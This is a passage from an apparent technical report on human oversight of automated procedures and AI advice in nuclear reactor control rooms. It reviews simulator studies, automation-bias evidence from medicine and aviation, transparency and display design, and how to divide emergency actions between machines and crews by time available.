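In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four simulator studies to see whether the lumberjack effect appears in realistic reactor work. Two of the studies, both from 2002, tested automated procedures.

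The first study took place at the French power company EDF. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p = 0.014). The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation, and a large value means the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The degree of automation had no reliable effect on how participants handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload.

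The experiment is weak evidence about licensed crews. The presentation gives conflicting accounts of who took part. According to one slide, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, which may be why the expected effects didn't appear. A later table lists licensed operators. The slide is more credible because it reports a specific weakness, whereas the table describes both 2002 experiments in the same words, which may have been copied from one row to the next. The participants also worked alone and didn't have to use the software. If each of them worked at all three levels of automation, the degrees of freedom for the F-test imply that there were only six.

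The second experiment, at the Halden project's laboratory in Norway, is much more relevant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes a full-scope simulator test in which eight licensed three-person crews each worked with manual procedures and with three degrees of automation.

In each run, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure software couldn't continue because the conditions for its next step weren't met. The crew was supposed to close a block valve, the same kind of step that finally stopped the leak at Three Mile Island. A new disturbance and then an automatic reactor trip activated the relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while other problems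 accumulated.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Response time to the fault | Slower | No reliable change |
| Task performance | Worse | No reliable change |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable change |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher; F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | No specific prediction | Less favourable; F(3,63) = 14.69 |
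| Operators' ratings of difficulty with the procedure | More difficulty | More difficulty; F(3,63) = 5.12 |

The overall result for situation awareness was borderline, but a separate test gave clearer evidence of a steady rise across the four conditions (p = 0.01). That trend accounted for about 30% of the variation. The operators' ratings support the lumberjack effect, but none of the performance measures do.

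In 2009, Halden researchers studied much more extensive automation, which took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening, or fallen "out of the loop", using poor performance, lapses in awareness, video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

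This result is useful because the operators weren't used to automation that ran the whole plant. But the experiment varied things such as the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, not the degree of automation, so it can't show whether the same crews would have done better with less automation.

The remaining study, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to measure automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce these classifications by counting what the controllers, protection systems and operators did, and for how long. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. The degree of automation may be easy to define in a laboratory game but very hard to measure in a plant where dozens of automatic devices work at once.

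### The critics and the reply

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the second 2002 experiment. Their best objection is that the procedure software never failed. It stopped where it should have after a relief valve stuck. They argued that a proper test of the claim would have required the software to become unavailable, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical fault. Another critic thought the stuck valve was a fair example of automation failure, since many real failures involve a fault in something the automation depends on.

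The objection from Wickens and colleagues matters most for AI advice, whichever side is right about the lumberjack effect in general. When procedure software stops, the crew knows it must take over, and nothing on the screen suggests the wrong action. But an AI adviser that mistakes a leak for a false start gives the crew a reason to turn off the pumps. The experiment shows that automated procedures don't necessarily make a crew worse at handling a plant fault, but it doesn't show how a crew responds to wrong advice.

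The number of crews was another point of dispute. Eight isn't unusual for this kind of research. *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (Converse, 1995) also tested eight teams, each with two licensed operators. But with so few crews, ordinary variation between runs can easily hide a real difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. The degree of automation still made no reliable difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the larger analysis's statistical power at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This is a good answer to the complaint about too little data, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, and the procedure software still hadn't given anyone wrong advice.

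Critics also suspected that crews would expect a stuck valve after seeing the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the crews hadn't just learned the answer. Some crews found the block valve, while others tried less useful approaches or never solved the problem. Their reply seems convincing, since a crew that had learned the answer should have closed the block valve quickly every time.

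Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the lumberjack effect concerns the contrast between routine work and failures, but the 2020 paper has no measure of routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's own tables also classify the experiment's performance result in two different ways. In 2018, they entered it under routine work and left the column for failures blank, but in 2020 they treated it as performance during a failure. Either label is defensible because the stuck valve interrupted a routine test, but a result that fits both can't do much to show how routine performance differs from performance during failures.

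The operators' ratings are hard to dismiss entirely. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions closely matched the subject of the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain them. Either explanation is possible, but if operators found the software hard to work with, plant managers would want to know why before using it in an emergency.

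### What it means to be aware of the plant

The argument about situation awareness is partly about what the researchers measured. At the end of each Halden scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant measurements on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. Operators might also have understood the accident only towards the end, which would have improved their ratings but not helped them earlier in the scenario.

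Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting the crew. They argued that experienced operators keep updating their picture of the plant as they work, so they can answer well afterwards. Critics also pointed to the overlapping confidence intervals for the four conditions, but this is weak evidence against the result because each crew worked under all four. The statistical test could therefore remove the differences between crews, while the published intervals still included them.

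Qing and colleagues measured awareness in a way closer to what the critics wanted, and got the opposite result. They trained 20 students in nuclear engineering and related subjects for three hours, then had each student handle a simulated broken steam generator tube three times. The students used paper procedures, on-screen copies with links between pages, and a computerised version that also displayed the readings and equipment needed for each step. At a random moment, the experimenters froze the simulation for three minutes and asked the students what was happening in the plant.

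The students performed best with the computerised procedures, scoring 21.9 points higher than with paper, and they reported the lowest workload. But their awareness scores were also lowest, an average of 0.165 below their scores with paper on what seems to be a 0-to-1 scale. They noticed less about the state of the plant and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Their understanding of what the readings meant didn't change reliably, perhaps because they had learned this before the experiment.

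Qing and colleagues suggest that students using the computerised procedures concentrated on the screen that gave them everything they needed and paid less attention to the other three. This is worrying for any system that relies on independent checks, because an operator who has stopped looking at the other screens won't see a gauge there that contradicts the software. However, the software didn't give wrong information in this experiment, and each student worked alone.

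Both results on awareness could be right. Automated procedures might help operators see which measurements matter but lead them to read those measurements less often. The results may also differ because the Halden participants had licences and colleagues, unlike the students. A trial could test this by asking licensed crews what the current readings are and how much they matter, preferably when the software is wrong.

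### When the instruments were wrong

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2019), Adams, Murchison and Bruneau of Sandia National Laboratories studied how a cyber-attack on the displays would affect a crew. They gave false readings to two licensed operators, one acting as supervisor and the other working the controls, on a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory.

The crew faced two kinds of leak. In one, valves opened between the reactor and a cooling system that couldn't withstand full reactor pressure. In the other, the pressuriser's relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The operators dealt with each leak three times, once with true readings and twice with false ones that made conditions look normal. Other faults were mixed in among these, which made the pattern harder to guess.

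The core had enough cooling in every run. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit and joked about a cyber-attack, and one run reminded them of Three Mile Island. They spent the first day of the experiment trying to diagnose the faults, then switched to just following the procedures, since diagnosis could wait until the plant was stable. They said this was how they would normally work.

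Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or in how well the operators thought they had performed, but finding one was unlikely with only one crew. The operators also received the true readings first, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels. Automatic safety systems contributed to the successful runs, so those runs don't show that the crew recognized every false reading.

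The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that procedures and automatic protection can help a crew manage an accident it hasn't fully understood. AI advice could weaken that defence if it also chose the procedure. After a false reading, the crew still decides what to do next and the following step may expose the error, whereas a wrong recommendation can send the crew directly to the steps for stopping injection.

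### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have tested the effects of wrong AI advice much more directly. Stein describes a large randomised trial in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed patients from case descriptions. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation to the biased advice reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

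Stein writes that the harm from biased advice was more than three times the benefit of accurate advice. That is true of the smaller gain, but for the larger one the ratio is about 2.6. The comparison also leaves out how often the advice is wrong. If accurate advice adds *b* points and biased advice costs *h*, the clinicians break even when the share of biased advice is:

*b / (b + h)*

With *h* at 11.3, that break-even share is about 20% for the smaller gain and 28% for the larger one. An adviser that was wrong less often would improve accuracy on average, so the trial is a poor argument for banning AI advice. But if losing a correct diagnosis to bad advice did ten times as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even share would fall to between 2.5% and 3.7%. In a reactor emergency, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit by that much. The calculation is rough because people who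 saw an adviser fail often would presumably rely on it less.

Smaller studies had similar results. Stein cites an experiment in which a computer gave trainee doctors deliberately inaccurate interpretations of heart tracings, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In several studies of medical decision aids, clinicians who got advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. These studies are better evidence of automation bias than average accuracy is, because the researchers knew what each clinician thought before seeing the advice.

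Machine advice can also improve decisions substantially. In a randomised trial, doctors judged a chest-pain scenario rather than real patients. Advice from GPT-4, now a very old model, raised their accuracy from 47% to 65% for one patient group in the scenario and from 63% to 80% for another. Some of the remaining errors may have come from following a mistake by GPT-4 and others from rejecting a correct answer, but the average scores don't show how many were of each kind. To measure undertrust, researchers have to record each doctor's first answer, the advice and the final answer, then count how often doctors kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice.

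Better models should make wrong advice rarer, but they may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Frequent errors keep users alert. Stein warns that people check less when a system is nearly always right, so the worst failures may come after they have learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

### From one doctor to a control-room crew

The medical results are a better guide to the direction of the effect in reactor crews than to its size. A clinician reading a case description has a fixed set of facts and gives one answer, while a reactor crew can check another gauge and see how the plant responds to its actions. If the crew stops injection on bad advice and the pressuriser level drops, the procedure requires it to restart the pumps. The shift technical advisor also rechecks the safety functions. These checks should catch many errors that would end up in a clinician's final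 answer, as long as the data for them doesn't come from the same faulty software.

According to Stein, systematic reviews find that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices but still make both omission and commission errors. Reactor operators are experts in their plant, though few will have handled a serious accident outside a simulator. They might reject bad advice about a familiar pump but accept bad advice about a combination of faults they have never seen.

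Airline pilots are probably more comparable to reactor operators than doctors are, since they also train on simulators and work from checklists. Stein describes experiments in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted other evidence. Some shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false alert, after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. A plant therefore can't rely on its operators' own predictions of whether they would override bad advice.

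Having several people in the room may help less than one would hope. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that someone else has checked. A reactor crew's formal division of work might prevent this, but only if one member has the job of checking the software against another source of information.

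Personal responsibility seems to offer some protection. In other experiments Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but those who only had to comply with a procedure weren't protected in the same way. A senior operator holds a personal licence and may have to approve an emergency departure, which should help. The effect could weaken if managers treated following the software as the safe choice for the operator's career.

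The medical results probably apply best to engineers in the technical support centre. They work away from the controls, using data that others send them, and judge forecasts whose errors may take hours to appear. Their work is closer to diagnosing a patient from a written case than to operating a pump and watching the flow.

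## What must a control room provide for operators to judge AI advice?

Operators can catch wrong advice only if the control room gives them a way to recognise it and enough freedom to act on what they find. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that must all be met for a person to oversee a machine effectively. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and intentions that fit the job.

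A control room with an AI adviser can meet all four conditions on paper and fail each of them in practice.

| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The software can't operate equipment, so the crew can ignore it | The advice arrives with seconds to spare, or the crew can no longer find the right procedure without the software |
| Knowledge | Every reading is available somewhere in the room | The gauge that contradicts the advice is several screens away, or its reading comes through the same faulty software |
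| Self-control | Operators are trained, rested and fit for duty | It is the tenth hour of an accident, and nobody can concentrate |
| Motivation | Operators know that safety comes first | Only the operator who rejects the advice has to explain why in writing |

### Power, knowledge and the will to refuse

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to affect the outcome, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. An operator who rejects advice to stop injection has a real option, even if an unattractive one, because they can leave the pumps running at some risk of overfilling the system. But an engineer in the technical support centre who begins to doubt a forecast after the emergency director has acted on it may have only a pseudo-option.

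People without a real choice may also stop trying to understand the situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. An operator who thinks refusing the AI's advice would change nothing has little reason to check a gauge on another panel.

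Accountability can make operators more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may go along with advice they doubt because they fear they couldn't justify overriding it. If the log required one line of reasoning for accepting important advice as well as for rejecting it, accepting would no longer be much easier than rejecting.

A plant can also require too much checking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 student answers. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. A reactor crew would probably feel the same about a screen that prompted them to verify dozens of readings, when two or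 three usually distinguish one diagnosis from another.

The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues describe one person, but in a control room they are divided among several people. A shift technical advisor may understand why the advice is wrong while a senior operator has the power to reject it, so the two need time to talk. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the job. Their list is useful for finding gaps in a design, but only tests with crews can show that a plant has closed them.

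### Seeing into the software and seeing through it

Designers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which Skraaning and colleagues call seeing into a system and seeing through it. An operator sees into automation when the interface shows what the automation is doing, why it is doing it, and what its limits are. Someone steering a robot remotely sees through the equipment when it works so smoothly that they seem to be handling the object directly. Boeing's MCAS was transparent only in this second sense. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the first sense "apparency".

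Operators can be unaware of parts of an AI adviser, such as a filter that hides minor alarms, even though they have to read its advice. Those parts determine what evidence reaches the crew.

A control room can't always show operators exactly how an AI produced its advice. Skraaning and colleagues describe three levels of understanding: full understanding of how the automation works, a simplified account that lets operators justify relying on it, and almost no understanding. An engineer can follow the rules in Kang and Lee's EGIS from reading to recommendation. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so operators would get the simplified account, which another program may have produced after the network reached its answer. That account can be clear and persuasive without being accurate. The crew is therefore better off checking the advice against plant conditions than against the software's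 explanation.

### What the Halden crews could see

The best evidence on transparency in reactor control rooms comes from three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that two of them concerned the small automatic devices found throughout a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning list the types in one Halden simulator: interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate variables such as temperature and pressure; limitations and protections, which keep measurements within operating and safety limits; and programs, which switch groups of equipment on or off in a set order.

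The remaining experiment was the 2009 start-up study described earlier, in which operators monitored software that carried out the procedure steps. The details in the table come from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 transparency experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022).

| | Two experiments on component automation | Start-up experiment |
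|---|---|---|
| What the transparent version added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, and spoken and visual messages | Two separate displays with the current step, alerts, coming actions and a history |
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
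| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in one experiment, no difference in the other | No difference |

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators in the start-up experiment had trouble watching both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in the kind of automation, the operators' job and where the information was displayed, so nobody can tell which difference removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson rightly extend their positive result only to component automation.

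Awareness improved only in the experiment where the crew learned from messages why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. But the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may measure confidence more than knowledge.

The two positive results may also be less reliable than they look. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two Halden experiments in which licensed operators dealt with malfunctioning automation, with or without explicit feedback about what it was doing. These are probably the experiments behind the two positive results, since the laboratory, the participants and the kind of feedback all match. In the original analysis, the feedback had no clear effect on overall performance in the first experiment but a clear effect in the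 second.

The results suggest that an AI adviser should show each piece of advice beside the readings it concerns and give a reason when equipment fails. A separate AI screen that needs constant watching seems a poor choice. However, none of the three experiments tested wrong advice, and to catch a wrong diagnosis, a crew needs more than a clear view of what the automation is doing.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

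Van de Merwe and colleagues are fairly optimistic about systems that make proposals for a person to accept or reject. In several of the experiments they reviewed, people with more information about the system's reasoning accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, without extra workload. But 12 of the 17 studies used people who weren't experts in the task.

In a later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display showed which conditions, such as rain, the software had taken into account and how it predicted they would affect each vehicle. With this information, the students judged the advice more accurately and decided faster. They could check the software's assumptions against the map, much as an operator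 checks advice against a gauge.

The same paper cites two earlier experiments in which most of the gain came from accepting correct advice more often, rather than from rejecting wrong advice more often. It also cites a 2021 study in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

A higher acceptance rate can't by itself show that people are judging advice better, because an explanation may simply make them more agreeable. Psychologists measure how well people tell good from bad with a quantity called *d′*:

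*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong scores zero, and someone who accepts 69% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice scores about 1.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice was 60.0% without explanations and 62.3% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In a rough calculation that pools all participants, *d′*, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, rises from about 0.27 to 0.35. Explanations therefore made people somewhat more likely to follow right advice, but people were still poor at spotting wrong advice.

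Other recent experiments had similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people considered explanations helpful but relied on wrong advice just as much with them as without. In one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's prediction. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the prediction did not detectably improve their accuracy.

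These participants weren't reactor operators, who would know much more about the subject of the advice. Still, the results are a good reason not to count fluent reasoning as a safeguard. The evidence for showing users facts they can check is better, but also mixed.

### Choosing what goes on the screen

Control rooms should display raw instrument readings beside the advice. The Halden and vehicle experiments indirectly support this, as does Qing and colleagues' study, in which students seem to have neglected their other screens. The readings must reach the display without passing through the AI system, or one bad data link could corrupt both the advice and the readings used to check it. If a plant can't provide a separate path for every reading, it should start with the few that would reveal the most dangerous mistakes, such as reactor pressure and the margin to boiling when the advice is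 to stop injection.

Showing the evidence for and against a diagnosis is sensible but less well tested. An operator who sees only the supporting evidence has to remember what else to look for. However, separating advice into parts doesn't automatically make people more critical. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested giving separate advice from each type of input, which could expose disagreements, but people corrected less of the wrong advice. The results in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggest that drawing attention to an AI's weaknesses can make people rely on it too little. Showing operators a reading from the current accident that contradicts the diagnosis would probably help more than a permanent notice that the software makes mistakes.

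Experiments on uncertainty displays have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside a recommendation. The vehicle experiment found no overall benefit either, apparently because students rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice when the software had low confidence. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft behaved similarly in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter. The confidence display made them less prone to automation bias, but many began rejecting all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

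Any percentage shown to operators must also have a clear meaning. The diagnosis model's 99.6% score in the earlier example compared only the accidents on its list, so displaying it could mislead the crew. Naming the second most likely accident and the reading that would distinguish it from the first gives the crew a check that could help resolve the uncertainty.

A warning that the plant's condition is outside the AI's training data is a plausible but unproven safeguard. It would address one of the worst weaknesses of AI diagnosis, but checking only whether each reading is within its usual range wouldn't be enough. At Three Mile Island, a high pressuriser level and a low reactor pressure might each have looked familiar, and the warning sign was that they occurred together. The system should name the unusual combination and withdraw the diagnosis, or at least stop presenting it as a recommendation.

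### Who answers first, and what happens when the software fails

People who see the AI's answer first tend to interpret the evidence to fit it, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the reasons human oversight can exist in name only. Sterz and colleagues describe two remedies. One makes users think about the case for a while before they decide, which partly counters anchoring but makes them like the system less. The other withholds the AI's answer until users have formed their own.

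Some experimental evidence supports having operators give their own answer before they see the AI's, but this doesn't always stop people from adopting wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, was wrong, and gave a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. This comparison was descriptive, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. Answering first also gives investigators a record of what the crew believed before seeing the advice, even if the crew later changes its mind.

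Waiting for the crew would be wrong if the software had found a danger nobody else had noticed. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the diagnosis for a short fixed period, but show a warning immediately if someone is about to do something that could uncover the fuel. Simulator trials should determine the length of that period.

Advice also competes with alarms for operators' attention. A crew may face dozens of alarms in the first minutes of an accident, and an AI message that flashes and sounds like an alarm adds another. The start-up experiment suggests that a display can take attention from the plant even when its contents are useful. Routine advice should therefore appear silently in a fixed place. Alarms may also work better with more than two states. The vehicle paper cites studies in which people did better with an alarm that had a "potentially too high" state between "ok" and "too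 high" than with an on-off alarm.

Confirmation boxes should also be used sparingly. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents confirm so many requests that they stop reading them. If a display requires confirmation of every minor step, the crew may also confirm a step that stops injection without reading the request.

Finally, the crew must be able to tell when the software has failed. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists ways that automation can mislead its users, including faulty sensors, operation outside its design limits, hidden changes of mode and functions that disappear. It also describes a Halden programme that tests individual operators on a simulated small reactor to find out how such failures affect them and what would help.

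If the data stop arriving, the display should remove the last recommendation, show the time of the last good data and state which functions have stopped. Leaving the recommendation on the screen unchanged is the worst response. The Halden result on messages that gave reasons offers some support for also stating the cause. The other measures are ordinary good engineering. Experimenters have yet to test them with AI advice, but there is little reason to wait for those tests before adopting them.

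### A display for a broken steam generator tube

Suppose a plant has four steam generators, A to D, and the reactor has just tripped. Reactor pressure and pressuriser level are falling. The crew suspects a broken tube and must identify and isolate the affected steam generator. If the crew isolates a healthy one, the leak continues and the crew loses one of its means of removing heat.

A display for this moment could have six areas, with contents like these.

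| Area | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plant readings, on a separate path from the AI | Reactor pressure; pressuriser level; water level and steam-line radiation for A to D; containment pressure and sump level; each with a ten-minute trend |
| Crew's diagnosis | "Broken tube, generator B", entered by the supervisor at 03:21 |
| AI diagnosis, hidden until 03:21 | "Broken tube, generator B. Next most likely: leak into the containment" |
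| Evidence | For: radiation is high on B's steam line, and B's level is rising although its feedwater is off. Against: C's level is also rising slightly |
| Next check | "Compare C's level with its feedwater flow. If the flow explains the rise, C is probably intact" |
| Limits and condition | "C's radiation monitor failed at 03:10 and is not in use. No training cases with two broken generators. Last data 03:21:40" |

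The readings take up most of the screen and stay in the same place in every accident. An operator can confirm the main point of the AI's diagnosis without reading it, because a steam generator that fills with its feedwater off must be getting water from somewhere else. Steady pressure and sump level in the containment are evidence against an ordinary leak, which would release water there.

The lower rows are for cases where the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. C's radiation monitor is out of service, so the lack of a signal from it isn't evidence that C is intact, and the software has never processed a case in which two generators failed together. A crew that saw only "generator B, 98%" would have no reason to look at C. With the lower rows, one operator can check C's feedwater flow while another prepares to isolate B.

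If the crew and the AI disagree, the display should show both diagnoses side by side in the same size and colour, with the instrument readings that distinguish them. A red box around the crew's diagnosis would imply that the question had already been settled in the AI's favour. If the supervisor hasn't entered a diagnosis after, say, two minutes, the display should show the AI's anyway.

The design is only a sketch. Its separate readings and its use of checkable evidence have some experimental support, but nobody has shown that combining them helps a licensed crew reject a wrong diagnosis. It could also give operators too much to read. If simulator crews ignored the lower rows, the designers should cut them down before asking for more training.

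### When the division of work shifts

A display can also change how much help it gives the operator as the accident develops. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research report for the NRC, defines adaptive automation as automation whose degree changes in real time in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. NuHF-Claw's safety gate is an example because it adjusts its help to the estimated risk of error.

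Adaptive automation is attractive because it could keep operators practised and involved when work is light, and help them when it is heavy. O'Hara and Higgins found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. But O'Hara and Higgins found little guidance for designing or reviewing such systems.

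The main hazard is an unexpected handover. During the tube rupture, software might start tracking the procedure's steps because the crew is busy. If a sensor then failed and the software stopped, the operators would have to resume tracking when they had the least time for it, perhaps without knowing which steps were complete. A badly designed handover combines the unprompted action and weak feedback that surprised the pilots Woods and Sarter studied. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has studied the choice between voluntary and forced handovers in aviation, and how much pilots can see of the automation's state and reasons.

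O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the same etiquette as human crew members. An operator who takes over a task from another says so and gets an acknowledgement. Software could do the same by proposing the change, waiting for an operator to accept it and listing the steps that are complete, under way and not started. If a busy crew doesn't answer, the task should stay where it is. If the software can't avoid a handover, such as after a sensor failure, the list should already be on the screen, because the software may not be able to produce it afterwards.

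The control room could also adapt the information it shows. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, since long explanations can cause too much reliance at other times. In a reactor emergency, low trust may be justified, and the software would display support for its advice just when the operator had found a reason to doubt it. Letting operators control the amount of detail seems safer, but *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people who could choose it were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. A fixed layout is probably better for emergencies, because operators can learn in training where everything is.

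An AI adviser that operates no equipment can still take over some of the crew's work by filtering out more alarms as the crew gets busier. The crew may easily miss this change because the screen shows fewer alarms. A permanent count of hidden alarms would show them how much information about the plant's condition the software was leaving out, and a single button would let them bring all the alarms back.

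## Should any emergency actions be left to machines alone?

Some emergency actions are already left to machines. When a measurement crosses its limit, the protection system drops the control rods without anyone's permission, and few engineers would want to change that. Letting the crew stop any machine action at any time would make some accidents worse. How far machines should be allowed to act without human approval, and whether this should ever include AI, depends mostly on how much time people have to respond and how well engineers can test the machine.

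### The case against a general veto

A machine that has to wait for an operator's consent may act too late to prevent damage. Control rods take a couple of seconds to fall, which is less time than an operator needs to read an alarm. If the machine acts first and the crew can cancel the action, safety depends on the crew not cancelling it by mistake. At Three Mile Island, the crew mistakenly overrode emergency cooling that had started correctly, and a crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake 18 months earlier.

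A little arithmetic shows how good a crew would have to be. Suppose the automatic response is wrong in a share *q* of emergencies. A crew with a veto catches a wrong response with probability *c*, but stops a correct one with probability *e*. If both mistakes do equal harm, the veto helps only when:

*q × c > (1 − q) × e*

If the automatic response is wrong once in 1,000 emergencies and the crew catches half of those errors, letting the crew override it prevents more errors than it causes only if they wrongly stop fewer than about one correct response in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but a crew in the first minute of an accident is unlikely to do that well. Later on, crew overrides can do more good than harm. The accident may no longer match anything the designers analysed, which makes the automatic response more likely to be wrong, and the crew has had time to check the instruments,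 which makes them less likely to stop a correct response.

The argument applies to stopping a protective action but has much less force against starting one, because a crew that can start one gives the plant another layer of protection, while a crew that can stop one may take a layer away. On February 25, 1983, the protection system at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey signalled a trip, but both breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Starting a protective action can still go wrong. At Davis-Besse in 1985, an operator trying to get ahead of the automatic system pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut off the backup feedwater to both steam generators.

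### Dividing the work by time

Designers can reasonably give an action to people only if:

*time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + margin*

Diagnosis usually takes up most of the time a crew needs to respond. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that the chance a crew has failed to diagnose a single abnormal event is about 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 after 30 minutes. These figures are largely expert judgement, but they show why 30 minutes became a popular dividing line between automatic and operator actions.

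German and British practice has long been to credit no operator action in the first 30 minutes of an accident, a window engineers call the grace period. The crew may act during it, but the safety analysis has to show that the plant stays safe if nobody does. The designers of the EPR, a large European reactor, set a grace period of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to go 72 hours without operator action after a design-basis accident. The United States has no single grace period for existing plants. Instead, the NRC reviews whether crews can carry out each credited action in time.

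The same action may need to be automated in one accident but not in another. At the NRC's reference plant, the crew must switch the pumps from the storage tank to the sump after drawing roughly 220,000 gallons. At 1,000 gallons a minute, the flow that two pumps delivered at Three Mile Island, this takes about three hours and 40 minutes. After a large break, the low-pressure pumps and containment sprays might together draw 14,000 gallons a minute, which leaves about 16 minutes. A plant with a 30-minute grace period would have to automate the switch for a large break, even though a crew could easily manage it after a small one.

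For the accidents in this report, a division by time might look like this.

| Action | Time available | Who or what starts it | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the control rods | Seconds | Protection system, or any operator at the controls | Nobody |
| Start emergency injection | Seconds to minutes | Protection system, with the crew as backup | Crew, after it has checked the margin to boiling and the pressuriser level |
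| Switch to the sump, large break | About a quarter of an hour | Automatic equipment, with the crew as backup | Crew, if the sump holds too little water |
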